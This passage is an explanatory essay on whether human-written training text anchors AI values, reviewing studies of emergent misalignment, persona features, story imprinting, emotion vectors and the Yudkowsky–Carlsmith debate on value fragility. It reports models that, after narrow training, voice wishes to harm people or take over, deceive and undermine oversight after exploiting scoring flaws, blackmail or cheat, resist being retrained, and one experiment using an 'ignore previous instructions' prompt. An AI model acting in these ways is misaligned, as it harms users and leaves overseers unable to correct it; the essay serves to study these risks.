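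An early preference could still affect a model's answers after later training had changed it. The researchers told the models to ignore previous instructions and give the other group's answer. In two-stage training, models that had been neutral in both stages changed their answers on 58 percent of the relevant questions. Models that were partisan after the first stage and neutral after the second did so on 5 to 7 percent. Models with similar agreement scores can therefore differ in how easily a prompt changes their answers.

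These experiments don't show whether pretraining, which comes earlier still, has an even more lasting effect, because their first stage was imitation training on the survey questions. The researchers also couldn't measure what the base models valued, because these models chose the first option on about 95 percent or more of the questions, whatever it was. Partisan opinions may also be unusually easy to change, since human text includes plenty of people on both sides. Values that most people share might be harder to train out of a model, though the experiments with bad medical advice suggest that this protection is weak.

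The last experiment by Liu and colleagues raises a different problem for premise 3. They had partisan models answer mathematics problems, general knowledge questions and common-sense puzzles, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the partisan leanings, although this training text contained no explicit opinion questions. Developers often train models on other models' output, so some of a model's values may come from text in which no reader could find them, rather than from the human ideas the text discusses.

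### Influence and good influence

Together, these experiments give good evidence that what a model learns before post-training can influence its later choices. They give much weaker evidence that this influence makes those choices humanlike or good, which the optimist's argument also requires.

Being good and being human-like are different standards, as the misalignment score illustrates. Many people designing their own successor would want to pass on their values, and most would resist being switched off, so the option that counts as misaligned is often the more human one. A model that scores 9 percent has moved closer to what developers want from an AI, but not necessarily to what people want for themselves. Ordinary text has few examples of an AI behaving as developers want, so the researchers had to have them written.

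The baseline model is the best test of what human writing does without such help. It was trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary text, including what people write about honesty and loyalty, yet it chose only slightly better than chance. Removing text about AI from the training data lowered its score from 45 to 31 percent, where lower is better. On this test, some of what people write about AI made the model's choices worse. The model may have had a fair concept of honesty that it did not connect with how an AI should behave. If so, premises 1 and 2 can be true of a model while developers still have to do a good deal of work to make premise 3 true.

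The same method can push a model's values in either direction. When documents were added at the end of training, those about good AI lowered the score to 1 percent, while those about bad AI raised it to 74 percent. Both sets used human concepts, since an AI that lies to its developers to gain power is following a human kind of plan. Imitation training likewise produced both loyally Democratic and loyally Republican models from the same network.

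The reward models are somewhat better evidence for the optimist. Either preference between love and freedom is well within the range of human opinion, and so are the differences among the reward models. But a small difference in scores can cause a large difference in behaviour. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model is equally likely to answer "love" and "freedom", and the reward for "love" is higher by 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of "love" by exp(0.1β), where β is the weight of the reward relative to the penalty for departing from the original model. If β is 1, the odds become only about 1.1 to 1. If β is 50, they become about 150 to 1, a much stronger preference than most people have.

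A more direct test of the optimist's claim would vary what a model reads about *people*. Researchers could add text in which people are honest even when it hurts their own interests, leave the text about AI unchanged, and apply the same post-training, including reinforcement learning. They could then give the model tasks in which a false report earns a higher score. If the added text made the model more honest in those tasks, human writing would be shaping its preferences as premise 3 requires. If only text about AI had this effect, developers would have to write the good examples themselves and could rely much less on existing human writing.

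## Does a model take on the wants of the characters it learned to write?

Stories about honest people can make a model honest only if something links those people to the model's own choices. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the most detailed account of what that link might be in *The Persona Selection Model*. All three work at Anthropic, which develops Claude. They propose that a network learns to write a great many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant, whose traits then largely explain how the chatbot behaves.

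### How post-training could pick a character

Knowing what people want makes it easier to predict what they will write. Marks and colleagues show the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completing a story about Linda, who asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to track what both characters want and what Linda doesn't know. The characters it can write this way, called personas, include real people, fictional figures, and real and imaginary AI systems.

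Post-training consists mostly of conversations between a user and the Assistant. At the start, the Assistant could be almost anyone, whether helpful, rude or manipulative. Each rewarded answer is evidence about who the Assistant is. Characters who would probably have given that answer gain weight, and the others lose it. As Bayes' rule, this is

*P*(character | answers) ∝ *P*(character) × ∏ *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, character),

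where *P*(character) is the weight the character has after pretraining, and *y*ᵢ is the rewarded answer to the input *x*ᵢ.

Whole characters compete here under the same kind of rule as "good for the user" and "approved by the user" did. This matters for anchoring because a character includes traits that the rewards didn't cover. A model rewarded for honest answers about cooking and tax might also become reluctant to cheat at cards, because people who give honest answers tend to be reluctant to cheat. Developers would then not need to score every case. But they won't want all of the extra traits. For example, Marks and colleagues expect an Assistant that dislikes answering harmful requests to dislike being retrained to answer them, which is a very human reaction.

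### Blazers, panic and paperclips

Some of the evidence comes from odd things chatbots write about themselves. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Developers had no obvious reason to reward any of this behavior, but it is easy to explain as imitation of human characters.

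Fictional AI characters also influence what a model writes. Researchers once began Claude Opus 4's answer with reasoning about hiding its secret goal, and the model gave the goal as "making paperclips". Post-training is unlikely to have encouraged this goal, but it is common in stories about AI.

These examples are good evidence of where a model's words come from but weaker evidence of its preferences, because a model can write about its ancestors without wanting what people with ancestors want. Experiments that change a model's character through training are more informative.

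### Insecure code and hostile answers

In the best-known of these experiments, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. But it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and expressed desires to harm people or take over the world. According to the follow-up study *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

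Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for an educational purpose. Neither kind of training produced the hostility. Since the educational version used essentially the same insecure code, the flaws alone can't have caused it. The educational request changed what the code implied about whoever would write it.

Some invented numbers show how the persona account explains both results. Suppose the Assistant starts out with a 98 percent chance of being a careful helper, who would put such a flaw in 1 percent of answers. It has a 1.9 percent chance of being a careless helper, who would do so in 20 percent, and a 0.1 percent chance of being a saboteur, who would do so in 50 percent. After two flawed answers, the careless helper is the most likely character. After four, the probability of the saboteur is about two thirds, and after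 ten, it is more than 99 percent. But if the user asked for flawed code, all three characters would supply it about equally often. The flawed answers would not be evidence of bad character, and the probability of the careful helper would stay at 98 percent.

The example also shows a weakness in the account, which is that it can fit either outcome. If we swap the 20 and the 50, training selects the careless helper, and nobody measured the real figures in advance. One reader of the essay objected that most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know any better, so the account's supporters could just as easily have explained a model that stayed friendly. The reply was that these flaws look malicious because there is no apparent reason for them, but the reader disputed that too. Marks and colleagues also cite a result whose opposite would have been harder to explain. A model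 trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and said that the United States has 38 states.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the insecure-code result at OpenAI and found that training on wrong advice had an even larger effect. The advice covered eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on wrong car advice for ten quick ways to make money, the first three were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

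Wang and colleagues also got the effect from reinforcement learning, by giving o3-mini, an early reasoning model, high scores for wrong answers. A score contains far less information than a written example, so the model can't simply have copied its hostility from hostile text. They suggest that the training draws on something the network already represents. About 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, which also fits this suggestion, because shifting a model back to a familiar character should take much less training than building good values from nothing.

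Stating that the code was requested is a less complete remedy than it first seemed. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tests a general version, in which developers add an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour look requested. The paper reports that models trained on the educational code still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data. When the researchers told these models "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", a small share of the hostile answers returned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) similarly found that after GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with an instruction to act as a malicious assistant, several innocent instructions brought out misaligned answers. The request had removed the hostility from ordinary conversations, but reminders of the training could still bring some of it back. This shouldn't happen if a requested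 flaw is no evidence of bad character at all.

### Searching the network for the villain

Wang and colleagues looked for the character inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into patterns called features. They trained the autoencoder on activity that the model's pretraining text had produced. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the model was trained on bad answers, then strengthened each one. Ten strongly affected misalignment, and the most powerful was one they named the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

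That feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, which is why Marks and colleagues consider it strong support for their account. The misaligned versions of o3-mini sometimes named a character in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT". Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text that matched the features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time.

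The Assistant seems to have a similar origin. Marks and colleagues describe research that found a direction in chatbots' internal activity running from characters unlike the Assistant to the Assistant, which lies close to helpful human professionals. The same direction exists in the base models, before any post-training. Marks and colleagues caution that the search could be biased towards their view, because researchers may recognise features inherited from pretraining more easily than new ones.

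Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that bad behaviour spreads from the training examples to similar questions, and that bad training doesn't switch on a general evil character. They took 822 questions that people had asked chatbots and measured, inside the original model, how far each lay from the average training prompt. They then trained the model on bad answers and scored how evil its reply to each question was. Replies tended to be less evil the farther the question lay from the training data, with a rank correlation that averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and data (−1 would mean exactly opposite orders). For models that had simply been told to be evil, the correlation averaged only −0.08.

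However, the four models told to be evil varied widely around that average. Their correlations ranged from +0.69 to −0.66, and the lowest was about as strong as the correlation after bad training. So a deliberately evil persona sometimes produces the pattern that was supposed to rule personas out.

Their other results fit the persona account less well. When they rewrote training examples in another format without changing the content, such as by turning bad medical advice into computer code, misaligned answers fell by about half on average. A malicious person would presumably be just as malicious in either format. They also tried to reduce misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice by removing the pattern of activity that they had linked to misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, but the medical model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 percent.

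Marks and colleagues can accommodate this, because they describe the Assistant as a range of characters whose weights shift with the context. But an account that allows for a villain on medical questions and a helper everywhere else predicts much less than one that gives the Assistant a single character. Traits would also be bundled together less reliably, including good ones, so kindness may fade with distance from the training examples if hostility does.

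### What people in stories can pass on

None of this involves the ordinary, decent people the optimist is counting on. *Story Imprinting* (2026) comes close to testing their influence, using thousands of short stories whose characters are all human.

Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories about one person helping another with an everyday problem. In a few of the stories, the person asking for help suddenly insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. With only 100 such stories in the set, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations in which the user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 percent of conversations with rude users.

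Another experiment measured preferences more directly. Researchers trained Kimi-K2.6, an open model, on 4,000 stories about people who help with spreadsheets or offer emotional support. In one set, the helper gives good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration hints that the helper dislikes the work. For example, the helper's fingers stop mid-keystroke when somebody mentions a range of cells. No character admits to the dislike, and the researchers discarded any story whose narration stated it outright. After training, the model became less likely to choose a spreadsheet task when it could offer emotional support instead. No character in the stories makes such a choice, so the hints about the helper's feelings had changed the model's own choices.

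Some characters had more influence than others. In another set of stories, helpful people start talking about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive people about crows. The trained Assistant was more likely to bring up bees. When the researchers instructed the model to be unhelpful, it picked up the habits of the unhelpful characters instead. They call this tendency to adopt more from similar characters the affinity effect, and used it to find out which people the Assistant resembles. The Assistant adopted more, including some moral beliefs, from characters with a passing connection to Yale or Cambridge than from otherwise identical characters at less prestigious universities.

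*Story Imprinting* notes that these results may conflict with the persona selection model. A story about a man named Alex is evidence about Alex, but not obviously about an AI assistant. One possible explanation is that the network represents similar characters in overlapping ways, so training that changes one also changes the others. Training would then spread traits between characters rather than select one of them.

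This is the most encouraging evidence so far for optimists, because a model took on a human preference from text that never mentioned AI. But the model took on the sabotage just as readily. It was also trained on the stories after post-training, in a small, concentrated dose, and learned them as answers to users who had asked for a story. We can't tell from this how much the huge number of contradictory stories in pretraining contributes to a chatbot's preferences.

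### Emotion concepts that change choices

If a model's preferences come partly from human characters, the concepts it uses to write those characters should affect what it chooses. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues tested this at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026).

The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each about a character who felt that emotion. They averaged the network's internal activity over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. The result was an emotion vector, a pattern of activity that goes with an emotion such as bliss or hostility.

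They then asked the model to choose between activities, using every ordered pair from a list of 64, and turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to rank high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to rank low (−0.74).

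A correlation like this could arise even if the emotion concepts had no influence, because defrauding the elderly is both unpleasant to think about and against Claude's training. So the researchers intervened. While the model processed half of the activities, they added an emotion vector to its internal activity. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an option that is *d* points ahead wins with probability

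*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A 50-50 choice would therefore become about 77 to 23 in favour of the "blissful" activity, or 85 to 15 against the "hostile" one. Across the 35 emotions tested, the size of the effect closely followed the original correlation.

These were choices between short descriptions, and adding "hostile" to an activity may partly change how the model interprets the activity. However, Sofroniew and colleagues report that emotion vectors also affected how often the model used blackmail or cheated on tasks, so the influence isn't limited to such choices. The emotion concepts probably come from pretraining, because *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers can read emotions from the internal activity of base models as accurately as from that of post-trained models.

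This supports premise 3, at least for emotions, since a concept learned from human text steers what the model chooses. Whether that makes the choices better depends on the emotion. Human writing contains plenty of desperate people as well as calm ones, and desperate people will do things that calm people won't.

Sofroniew and colleagues add that none of this implies that Claude feels anything. They also found no lasting pattern of activity that tracks the Assistant's mood, although the network could track it in other ways.

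### The actress in the bar

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is a mistake to infer anything about the network from the people it can write. In *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, a page of their online supplement, they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a particular bar would say next. Nobody would expect her to become drunk in the process. If she did, her thinking would get sloppy and she might confuse one drunk, Alice, with another, Carol, which would make her predictions worse. Someone who kept adjusting her brain to improve the predictions would therefore learn not to make her drunk.

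They argue that the machinery for predicting many people differs from the machinery for being one of them. People often predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place, but this works only because human brains are so alike. A network starts out with nothing in common with the people it predicts. Good prediction also requires tracking several possibilities at once, which is different from living through any one of them. Even if a company trained a model on only kind remarks, they write, the kindness "wouldn't be real".

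The argument is persuasive about feelings, but for anchoring, what the underlying model feels matters less than whose goals determine the system's behavior. If the Assistant character determines every choice the system makes, then the system has the Assistant's preferences, regardless of what it feels.

Drunkenness is also a convenient example because it would make the actress worse at her job, while kindness wouldn't necessarily. Once post-training starts to reward what the Assistant writes, no training pressure keeps a preference for kindness out of the network.

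A real actress can also step out of her part because she has a life outside the theatre. Marks and colleagues point out that an actor who wanted a raise could have Hamlet argue for better pay. A network has no such life, so any aims of its own must have come from some stage of its training. Pretraining probably gives it no long-term aims, but post-training could still create them. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for an additional argument that training an actress to play a kind character makes her kind, and the network's lack of an earlier life doesn't provide one.

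The two views lead to different predictions about what the network does when the Assistant isn't speaking. If it has aims of its own, they might show then, but if it merely predicts text, it should just continue the text it is given. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation markers. The model continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file and showed no sign of any aim of its own.

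In a second test, the researchers wrote a message in which a *user* flips a coin to decide Claude's next task. Heads meant a simple question about dice, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. They cut the message off just before the outcome and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Over many versions of the test, it favoured the outcome that led to the task the Assistant preferred, whereas its base model typically gave both outcomes about the same probability.

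This result counts against the view that a chatbot is still only a predictor, since a predictor should treat the coin as fair. It also counts against the actress argument. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a simulation doesn't usually "leak out" and change the predictor, but here the Assistant's preference affected a sentence that the Assistant wasn't writing. The *Story Imprinting* results look like leaks as well. In the coin test, at least, the leaked preference was the aversion to harm that developers had tried to instil, rather than something alien.

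Marks and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from the coin test, because an agent behind the mask would give the same result if it happened to share the Assistant's preferences. Neither test could detect an aim that affects only other kinds of choices.

### What heavy reinforcement learning does to the character

AlphaZero pursued victory at chess without having learned to write characters, so reinforcement learning can produce goals that don't come from a persona. Marks and colleagues leave open whether this happens in language models. They describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no wants of its own. At the other, it is like a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off.

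Their most useful example is an intermediate case, in which a network can write two characters: Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the network to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to write a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, Bob is telling the truth and Alice never gets the question, so neither character is dishonest, but the system still deceives its users. A search of the network for a dishonest character would find nothing. Similarly, a model trained to keep users engaged could pursue that goal by switching between characters, even if none of them has it.

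The main reason to expect characters to keep controlling the model's behaviour is that the model has already learned them. Marks and colleagues compare training to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for many purposes instead of growing a second set. The comparison is apt but not entirely reassuring, because a bat's wing and a human hand share a bone structure yet do very different things. The Assistant could likewise remain recognisable as a character while its aims moved away from those of anyone in human writing. One participant in the discussion of the essay expects heavy training on long tasks to have a similar effect. The model would still describe itself as honest, but its meaning of "honest" would gradually widen to include whatever helps finish the task.

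Evidence on this is thin. In the o3-mini experiments, reinforcement learning seems to have drawn on familiar characters, but the training was narrow and rewarded bad answers that a stock villain might give. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring of real programming tasks, it became more inclined to deceive people and undermine their oversight, but not broadly malicious. That looks more like a set of habits that suited the task than a change of character. Marks and colleagues mention research in which fewer than 1 percent of a post-trained model's features were new, but nobody knows how important those few are. Their impression is that the persona account predicted behaviour about as well at the end of 2025 as at the start, even though developers had greatly expanded post-training. They find it plausible either that this will last or that it won't.

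A model's written reasoning might give an early warning. When training scores only the final answer, the words in the reasoning don't have to keep their ordinary meanings, and the model could drift into a private language that people can't follow, sometimes called neuralese. Marks and colleagues aren't sure whether their account rules this out. If the network treats the reasoning as the Assistant's own thoughts, it should stay readable, because people in books think in ordinary words. If the reasoning is only a calculation used to produce the answer, the account gives no reason to expect it to stay readable.

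In 2025, the reasoning of o3-mini was still clear enough for another model to count its references to strange personas, even after training that rewarded bad answers. But those training runs are weak evidence about far longer ones, and text can look like English after its words have changed their meaning. Researchers could check for this by having people rewrite a model's half-finished reasoning in their own words and letting the model continue from the new version. If it solves fewer problems that way, the original wording carried something that the people missed. Repeating this check and the coin test throughout a long reinforcement learning run would show whether the model's language and the Assistant's preferences drift, and whether they drift together.

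## Why agents with the same concepts can choose differently when options are new

Suppose post-training works as the optimist hopes, and a model's goals come from a decent character who thinks in human concepts. According to premise 4, the model will still choose as people would when its options are new. This doesn't follow from the other premises, because two agents can have the same concepts and make the same choices throughout training, yet weigh those concepts differently.

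### A worked example

A hypothetical assistant chooses between answers to a user who wants advice on a business plan. Each answer has a helpfulness, *h*, and a pleasantness, *p*. In training, the two are always equal and range from 1 to 5. A person ranks the answers by *h* alone, while the assistant ranks them by 0.5*h* + 0.5*p*. Later, the assistant is given video tools and can make a delightful short film about the user that contains almost no advice.

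| Answer | *h* | *p* | Person's score (*h*) | Model's score (0.5*h* + 0.5*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The film (new) | 1 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |

The person and the model agree exactly on the five familiar answers. The film scores 5.5 for the model, above the old best of 5, but only 1 for the person. They differ only in how much weight they give to helpfulness and pleasantness. If a researcher asked the model how helpful the film is, it would correctly answer 1, and the person would agree that the film is very pleasant.

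More training on the same five answers would not have helped. Suppose the model scores answers by *ah* + *bp*. When *h* equals *p*, the score is (*a* + *b*)*h*, so any two weights that add up to 1 reproduce the person's scores exactly. The film's score is *a* + 10*b*, or 1 + 9*b*, which depends entirely on the weight on pleasantness. Sweetness and nutrition diverged in much the same way.

The example proves only that such a disagreement is possible. Real training data includes blunt warnings and charming nonsense, and every accurate judgement of such an answer helps separate the two weights. Whether premise 4 holds depends on how large an error can remain after realistic training, and on how much harm that error does once the options change.

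### How new options enlarge a small error

In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what’s the problem?*, a page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations unlike its training, because it would have more options and could invent new ones. They add that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme. They quote Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, who says that a system whose goal depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care about one of those variables.

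The effect appears when the model designs its own answers. Suppose it has 10 units of effort, and each unit can add either one point of helpfulness or two points of pleasantness. An answer scores 0.5 × 10 = 5 if all the effort goes into helpfulness and 0.5 × 20 = 10 if it all goes into pleasantness. Every mixture scores something in between, so the model puts all its effort into pleasantness and gives no help. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem of linear programming that guarantees this kind of result whenever the score is a weighted sum and the limits on the options are straight lines.

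However, the same calculation shows that the weights don't have to be exactly right. If the model puts a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on pleasantness, the all-help answer scores 7 and the all-pleasant answer scores 6, so the model does precisely what the person wants. In general, if a unit of effort buys *r* times as much pleasantness as helpfulness, the model chooses to help when its weight on helpfulness, *w*, satisfies

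*w* > *r* / (1 + *r*).

The weight has to be above two thirds when *r* = 2 and above 0.99 when *r* = 99. The precision developers need therefore depends on how easily new technology can supply whatever the model overvalues.

In an earlier essay, *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith says that Russell's remark "really doesn't cut it" as an argument that slightly wrong values lead to disaster. He wants to know when and why the wrong values start to lead to different choices from the right ones. The theorem also leaves out diminishing returns. If the model's score were 0.5√*h* + 0.5√*p*, so that each extra point mattered less, the model would put a third of its effort into helpfulness when *r* is 2, and a hundredth when *r* is 99. The user would still get some help, though much less than the person would have given.

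### The narrow target

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even such a partial success would be worth much. In the supplement, they answer the argument from human data by writing that "caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target". *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of the supplement, explains why. An AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might work out the best possible day and repeat it forever. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this particular mistake, because engineers who could instil every value but one could almost certainly stop the AI from acting until they had finished. They use the example to show that an agent can share nearly all our values and still produce a future that we would hate.

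They then consider an AI with millions or billions of preferences, one of which is for "free people getting what they want". They give two reasons to doubt that devoting a billionth of the universe's resources to this preference would be plenty for us.

One reason is that an agent's preferences affect each other. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or give anaesthetic to animals that parasites are eating alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly want to change them in some ways.

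The other reason is that "free people getting what they want" has many meanings. Yudkowsky and Soares give three illustrations, which they don't intend as forecasts. The AI might grant every wish, including a wish for everyone to die. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them, since they are the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares think we overlook such possibilities because we usually deal with other humans, "with whom we invisibly share an enormous reef of values".

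The film's maker has the right concept of helpfulness but gives it too little weight, so with diminishing returns the user still gets some real help. An AI that spends its billionth on nematodes makes a different error by putting the weight on something that only resembles what we meant, and increasing that weight would only produce more nematodes. An optimist who relies on premises 1 and 2 can point out that a model that has learned the human concept of a person knows that nematodes aren't people. But this helps only if the model's preference uses that concept, and not a neighbouring one that fitted the training scores just as well.

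Yudkowsky now emphasizes near misses like the missing love of novelty less, because he thinks current methods will miss by more. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he expects that an AI will get some terms of its utility function (the formula it uses to score outcomes) roughly right in training, but that "their max outside the training distribution is way different from where you hoped". For example, the score 0.5*h* + 0.5*p* is highest for the most helpful of the familiar answers, but once the model has video tools, it is highest for whatever is most pleasant.

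Yudkowsky and Soares think developers could, in theory, hit the narrow target. They say in a footnote that developers could aim an AI at whatever people are trying to do, including what people would want if they were wiser, without having to list every human desire and give it a permanent weight. But Yudkowsky and Soares think today's training methods are much too crude for this.

Carlsmith's earlier essay includes a reply from the researcher Katja Grace that human faces are fragile too, in the sense that a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet systems that have learned to generate faces from examples almost never leave out the nose. This is a good reason to doubt that learned values will be missing some obvious part. It is less reassuring about extremes, because a face generator produces typical faces rather than searching all possible images for the one that scores highest as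 a face.

### Honesty, cats and filters

Carlsmith's main reply depends on this difference between recognising and maximising. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that a very powerful AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would create a nearly worthless world if it pursued them as hard as it could. But he wants developers to instead build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to do certain things, such as resist being shut down or deceive the people in charge. He argues that these refusals can tolerate more error than goals can.

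Carlsmith begins with an AI that is safe partly because it won't lie, even when a lie would gain it power. Suppose it cares about schmonesty, the near-copy of honesty, instead. It may still refuse to lie in every situation it actually meets. Similarly, if we trust Sally to be honest in some unusual situation, her far-fetched disagreements with Bob make us a little less sure about him, but they don't mean that he will lie. Carlsmith adds that an AI can behave strangely in a new situation without trying to seize power, and he thinks people who argue that alien motives lead to disaster tend to overlook this possibility.

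Next, Carlsmith compares recognising a cat in an unusual photograph with making the most cat-like image possible. A classifier with a slightly wrong concept of a cat will usually recognise the cat, because nobody picked the photograph to exploit the classifier's mistakes. A search for the most cat-like image selects for the highest classifier score, even when that score is a mistake. Carlsmith therefore suspects that recognition doesn't require as accurate a concept.

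There is some doubt about how to test this. In a December 2025 talk at the research centre Constellation, Carlsmith mentioned that ChatGPT draws a cat when asked for the maximally cat-like picture. In the essay, however, he favours a stricter test, in which researchers search directly for the input that a network scores highest as a cat. Asking the model may not reveal that input, just as people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them. He also wonders what the same kind of search would find in a human brain, and whether we would recognise the result as human-like.

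Finally, Carlsmith argues that a rule such as "don't lie" works more like recognition, and he calls it a filter on actions. Honest people rule out lies, then choose among the remaining options on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest thing they could say. They also don't try to minimise the number of lies in the world, and might refuse to tell a lie now even if refusing will lead them to tell five later. Even if an AI did look for the most "schmonest" action, he sees no particular reason why that action would involve taking over the world. Almost any ambitious long-term goal, by contrast, gives an agent some reason to want power.

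Carlsmith notes that writers on AI risk have argued that value is fragile, though he considers their arguments underdeveloped. He knows of no comparable argument that getting an AI's refusals slightly wrong would probably lead to a catastrophic power grab.

Suppose the person and the model in the business-plan example also filter answers. The person rejects any answer with *h* below 3, and the model rejects any answer with *h* + 0.1*p* below 3.

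| Answer | *h* | *p* | Does the person accept it? | *h* + 0.1*p* | Does the model accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | no | 1.1 | no |
| B | 2 | 2 | no | 2.2 | no |
| C | 3 | 3 | yes | 3.3 | yes |
| D | 4 | 4 | yes | 4.4 | yes |
| E | 5 | 5 | yes | 5.5 | yes |
| The film | 1 | 10 | no | 2 | no |
| A far more pleasant film | 1 | 30 | no | 4 | yes |

The model's rule differs slightly from the person's, but the two rules agree on all five familiar answers and on the film. An equally unhelpful film passes the model's rule only if it is at least twice as pleasant as the first. This is the sort of tolerance Carlsmith has in mind.

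But the comparison with the earlier ranking is a little unfair, because here pleasantness counts for a tenth as much as helpfulness, while in the ranking the two counted equally. A filter doesn't protect against badly wrong weights. If the model had accepted every answer for which 0.5*h* + 0.5*p* was at least 3, the first film would have passed easily.

A filter does change the model's incentive to search for extreme options. Ranking answers by 0.5*h* + 0.5*p* rewards making each film more pleasant than the last. With a filter, extra pleasantness gains nothing once an answer has passed, so the model won't search for a film with *p* = 30 unless something else makes it worthwhile.

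### Planners that look for gaps

Something else often will, because developers want AI systems to get things done. Suppose the developers also tell the model to keep its costs down. A point of helpfulness costs 1, since good advice takes research, and a point of pleasantness costs 0.05. The cheapest way to pass the filter on helpfulness alone is an answer with *h* = 3 and *p* = 0, which costs 3. An answer with *h* = 0 and *p* = 30 also passes but costs only 1.50. A model that plans well will choose this useless answer, even though it doesn't like pleasantness and never breaks its rule.

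If a point of pleasantness cost more than 0.10, the model would choose to give advice. The relative price matters here as it did for the ranking, because pressure to save money makes the model search for the weakest point in its own filter. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. When developers forbid one bad strategy, the planner finds a similar one they didn't forbid.

Carlsmith considers this one of the two biggest problems for his approach. The other is how much weight to give a prohibition, such as one on lying. If it gets too little weight, the AI will lie when enough is at stake. If it gets infinite weight, the AI may become obsessed with tiny chances that something it says will count as a lie, and stop being useful. An AI that won't lie itself might also build another AI that will.

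He also points out that the problem of gaps would remain even if an AI's concept of honesty were perfectly human. If the AI wanted some long-term result badly enough and had thousands of easy routes to power, it could probably find one that involved no lies. Better anchoring would remove the gaps between the model's rule and ours, but our own rules would still have gaps, and people have never had to defend those rules against such a capable planner.

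Carlsmith gives several answers. Developers can use security measures to reduce the number of routes open to the AI, which leaves fewer for the rules to block. Many of the most dangerous actions, such as an AI copying itself to an outside computer, are fairly easy to describe and forbid in advance. A broad motive like following instructions may also fail more safely than a single prohibition. If the AI is trying to make money only because it was instructed to, a weaker commitment to instructions also weakens its reason to make money, which would make it less useful but not obviously more dangerous.

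A commenter on the essay doubts that an AI would hold such rules deeply enough. The commenter argues that people keep to their principles largely because of how they see themselves, which depends on other people's approval, whereas an AI trained mainly for results would learn to plan for results and treat its rules as external constraints. The commenter would prefer an AI whose central goal is to keep people in control, because its planning would then support the rules instead of working against them. The evidence on personas weakens this objection somewhat, since post-training seems to give a chatbot something like a character to live up to. But the objection concerns training that rewards results much more heavily, and there is little evidence about that kind of training.

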